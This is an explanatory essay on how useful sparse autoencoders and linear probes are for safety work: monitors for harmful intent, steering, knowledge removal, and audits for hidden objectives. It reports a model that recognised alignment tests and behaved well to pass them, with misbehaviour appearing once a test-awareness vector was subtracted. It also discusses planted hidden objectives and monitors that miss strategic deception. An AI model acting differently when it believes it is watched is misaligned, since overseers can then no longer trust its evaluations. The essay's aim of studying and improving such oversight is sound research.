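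The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Classifiers that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

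Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a classifier built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. One reason it failed is that an SAE loses information when it re-expresses activations in new coordinates. When the test prompts resembled the training data, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUC only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but the gap grew to 0.048 on the new prompts. A theorem guaranteeing that the dictionary is unique would not restore that information.

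Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the idea on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they tried several kinds of classifier and kept the one that did best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no average improvement when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

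They also tested eight datasets in which the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in language or in naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression here too. Some of the chosen features were irrelevant to the task. Keeping only the one of eight features that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUC on two of three datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052.

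A linear probe can still fail because of its training data, whatever coordinates are used. Suppose all the deceptive examples and none of the honest ones come from role-play. A probe that detects role-play would then classify the training data perfectly, but it would miss a deceptive progress report. The remedy is to add examples of honest role-play and of deception outside role-play.

The concept that people label may also differ from the one the model uses. In an online discussion of the Google DeepMind results with the researcher Sam Marks, one commenter imagined that the model represents "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as people define it. An SAE that found this concept would describe the model correctly but still match the human labels less accurately than a probe trained on them. A monitor, however, needs to detect harmful intent as people define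 it.

### Suppressing a feature for the stated reason

A method that detects a concept well can be poor at steering a model with it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and steering, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each steered text three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a text that gets zero on any of them scores zero overall.

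| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

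The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. A high detection score is therefore not evidence that suppressing the same direction would control the behaviour.

Wu and colleagues admit that the automatic labels partly caused the SAEs' poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up by labelling features with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept only the best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature. These features steered Gemma 2 9B nearly as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

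That comparison somewhat favors the SAEs, because the LoRA score comes from a different set of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. But SAE features came close to prompting when graded on whether the output contained the concept. The labels mostly matched what the features do, even when Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the step that selected features for their effect on the output.

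A developer has already used steering in a safety assessment. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%.

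This finding relies on the assumption that awareness of being tested is a direction in activation space. The experiment directly supports the interventional claim that subtracting the vector increased misbehaviour. The stated reason, that the model had behaved well *because* it recognised the tests, needs more evidence. If the vector also contained some general caution, subtracting it could have caused misbehaviour that the model would never show in ordinary use. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this work.

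Subtracting other vectors of the same length would be a useful control, as would checking whether the same edit causes misbehaviour in situations that the model already represents as real. Neither control would rule out parasite features, which affect the behaviour through a direction unrelated to the stated concept.

The 8% rate is still a reason to investigate, even if the vector blends several concepts. If the rate had stayed at 0%, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the edit might have removed only some of the model's awareness.

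### Removing a piece of knowledge

To remove a fact, a researcher has to find every part of the network that can supply it and disable those parts without damaging neighbouring facts. A block of related features is too coarse for this, because deleting a block that contains all of a model's virology would remove ordinary medicine along with the dangerous details.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested edits on a task where the relevant information is known. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary". For comparison with SAEs, they built a dictionary from labelled examples, with one vector for each name in each role and one for each order of the names. Some SAEs trained on this task let them edit the names and their order about as well as the labelled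 dictionary did.

Makelov and colleagues' tests also show how to check a claim that deleting dictionary elements removed information from a model. They replaced the SAE's reconstruction with an average vector, kept the reconstruction error, and measured how much worse the model did. If the model can still choose the right name, the reconstruction error contains information about the answer that deleting dictionary elements would not have removed.

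A failed probe doesn't show that information is gone. Suppose that, after an edit, one coordinate is 2 or −2 for texts about a certain pathogen and 1 or −1 for other texts, with both signs equally likely. A linear probe on this coordinate has an AUC of 0.5, but squaring the coordinate, which later layers could also do, separates the two groups perfectly.

Causal abstraction is a better basis for the claim, because it concerns what the network can still do with the information. But the intervention tests have to cover many ways of asking a question. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits to a model's knowledge can revert when someone paraphrases the question. Results from using SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge have been discouraging. Kantamneni and colleagues report that Farrell and co-authors tried to remove knowledge about bioweapons by holding related SAE features at fixed values,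 which was less effective than simpler methods.

### Ruling out a hidden objective

Claiming that something has been removed from a model partly means claiming that no other copy of it exists. Showing that a model has no hidden objective is harder, because nobody knows in advance what the objective would be. One explanation that holds up under testing is enough to show that a model has a hidden objective, but to show that it has none, a researcher must rule out every explanation that includes one and fits the same evidence.

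The first obstacle is an incomplete dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. The auditor's method finds 8% of such objectives and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to 9.3%. With a method that finds 95%, it would fall to about 0.6%. Real objectives may be easier or harder to find than the artificial features, but researchers can't conclude much from finding nothing unless they know how often their method succeeds.

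Marks and co-authors took a step towards measuring this in 2025. They fine-tuned a model to have a hidden objective, then asked other researchers, who didn't know what it was, to find it. Google DeepMind counts extracting this objective among the successes of SAEs. However, Marks says that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

A set of such exercises could estimate how often an audit succeeds on objectives like the planted ones. But an objective that arose gradually during ordinary training might have no telltale documents in the training data, and it might be spread over several features that look harmless individually.

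Greater uniqueness wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because two SAEs could agree perfectly on a dictionary that lacks the objective. A theorem about latent factors would help only if it guaranteed that the method recovers all of them and if the objective were a factor that varies in the data. An objective that becomes active only after deployment may be constant across all the text the auditor has.

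Causal abstraction has a similar limit. A proposed algorithm that leaves out a model's hidden objective could predict the effect of every tested intervention and still fail on the rare input that triggers the objective. Barez and colleagues likewise think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle poorly.

### Keeping track of a feature through further training

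Developers often train a model further after studying it, so they need to know whether an old monitor or steering vector still works. Suppose a probe reads deception from the first coordinate of the activations, and further training swaps that coordinate with the one for formality. The model still represents deception just as clearly, but the probe now detects formal writing. The researcher can refit it with new labelled examples. A change of sign would be worse for a stored steering vector, because subtracting it to reduce deception would now increase deception.

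Researchers often assume that features survive chat training. Wu and colleagues had no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so they followed common practice and used SAEs trained on the base model. But such a dictionary may lack concepts that become important in conversation. Smith and colleagues found that SAEs detected harmful intent better after further training on real chat replies.

After such an update, a matching position in the dictionary is weak evidence that a feature has stayed the same, because the new SAE started from the old one. A better check is to run both models on the same texts and see whether the feature responds to the same ones, which tests whether it still tracks the same latent factor. Only interventions in both models can test whether it still has the same effect on what the model writes.

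### Usefulness instead of uniqueness

Some researchers think the search for unique features is the wrong priority. In "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", Nanda and co-authors explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a goal that matters for safety and measures progress on a proxy task, a problem in today's models that resembles the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning.

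The team's argument draws partly on their own experience with SAEs. They spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, but couldn't say what a smaller error would make possible. They learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. They conclude that SAEs are powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but that someone who already knows what to study should build a labelled dataset. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did no better than the simple steering vector.

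The position is strongest for monitors. A monitor has to give correct warnings, and researchers can measure this directly on new data. The position also allows understanding as a goal, since a proxy task can test a prediction about how a model works. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, deleting that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In their view, this amounts to requiring identifiability. They think the failure of SAE probes on shifted data was predictable, because the training data hadn't determined which features should carry over.

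This objection is fair, but the same experiments show its limits. Linear probes also come with no guarantee of a unique direction, yet they generalised better. Identifiability theory can explain why a method might fail on new data, but it didn't predict which of these two methods would fail more.

Other critics ask how researchers would notice that a proxy has become misleading. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so does very well on a test full of them but misses strategic deception. The team recommends regularly looking for ways in which the proxy and the goal could diverge, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable review, objects that the framework doesn't explain how to detect a silent failure. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticises judging tools by a chosen metric. A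 commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects instead that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful; Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted what mechanics would make possible.

### Discovery, and action without labels

Discovery needs less uniqueness than action because a researcher can check a suggestion before relying on it. While preparing their data on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected the data, and it didn't matter whether another SAE would have found the same feature.

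Even here, simpler methods can work about as well. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find flaws in datasets, then obtained similar results without SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe this as a pattern in which SAEs looked promising at first but lost their advantage once they found a strong alternative.

Marks sees SAEs as something like a clustering method that is loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. He thinks many people valued them as a step towards "enumerative safety", which depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. He thinks those people have good reason to be disappointed. In his view, if interpretability is ever going to be useful, it should already be useful when it is vague and approximate.

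But he puts less weight on discovery than on controlling a model's reasoning when no available data isolate the part that needs to change. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, no labels can separate profession from gender. A person could still read the descriptions of the SAE features the classifier uses and delete the features about gender.

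Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so this example doesn't prove that SAEs are needed. Still, uniqueness matters most in cases like this one, because the researcher has no labelled examples that could reveal whether a supposed gender feature also carries information about the profession, and has to trust that it contains only gender.
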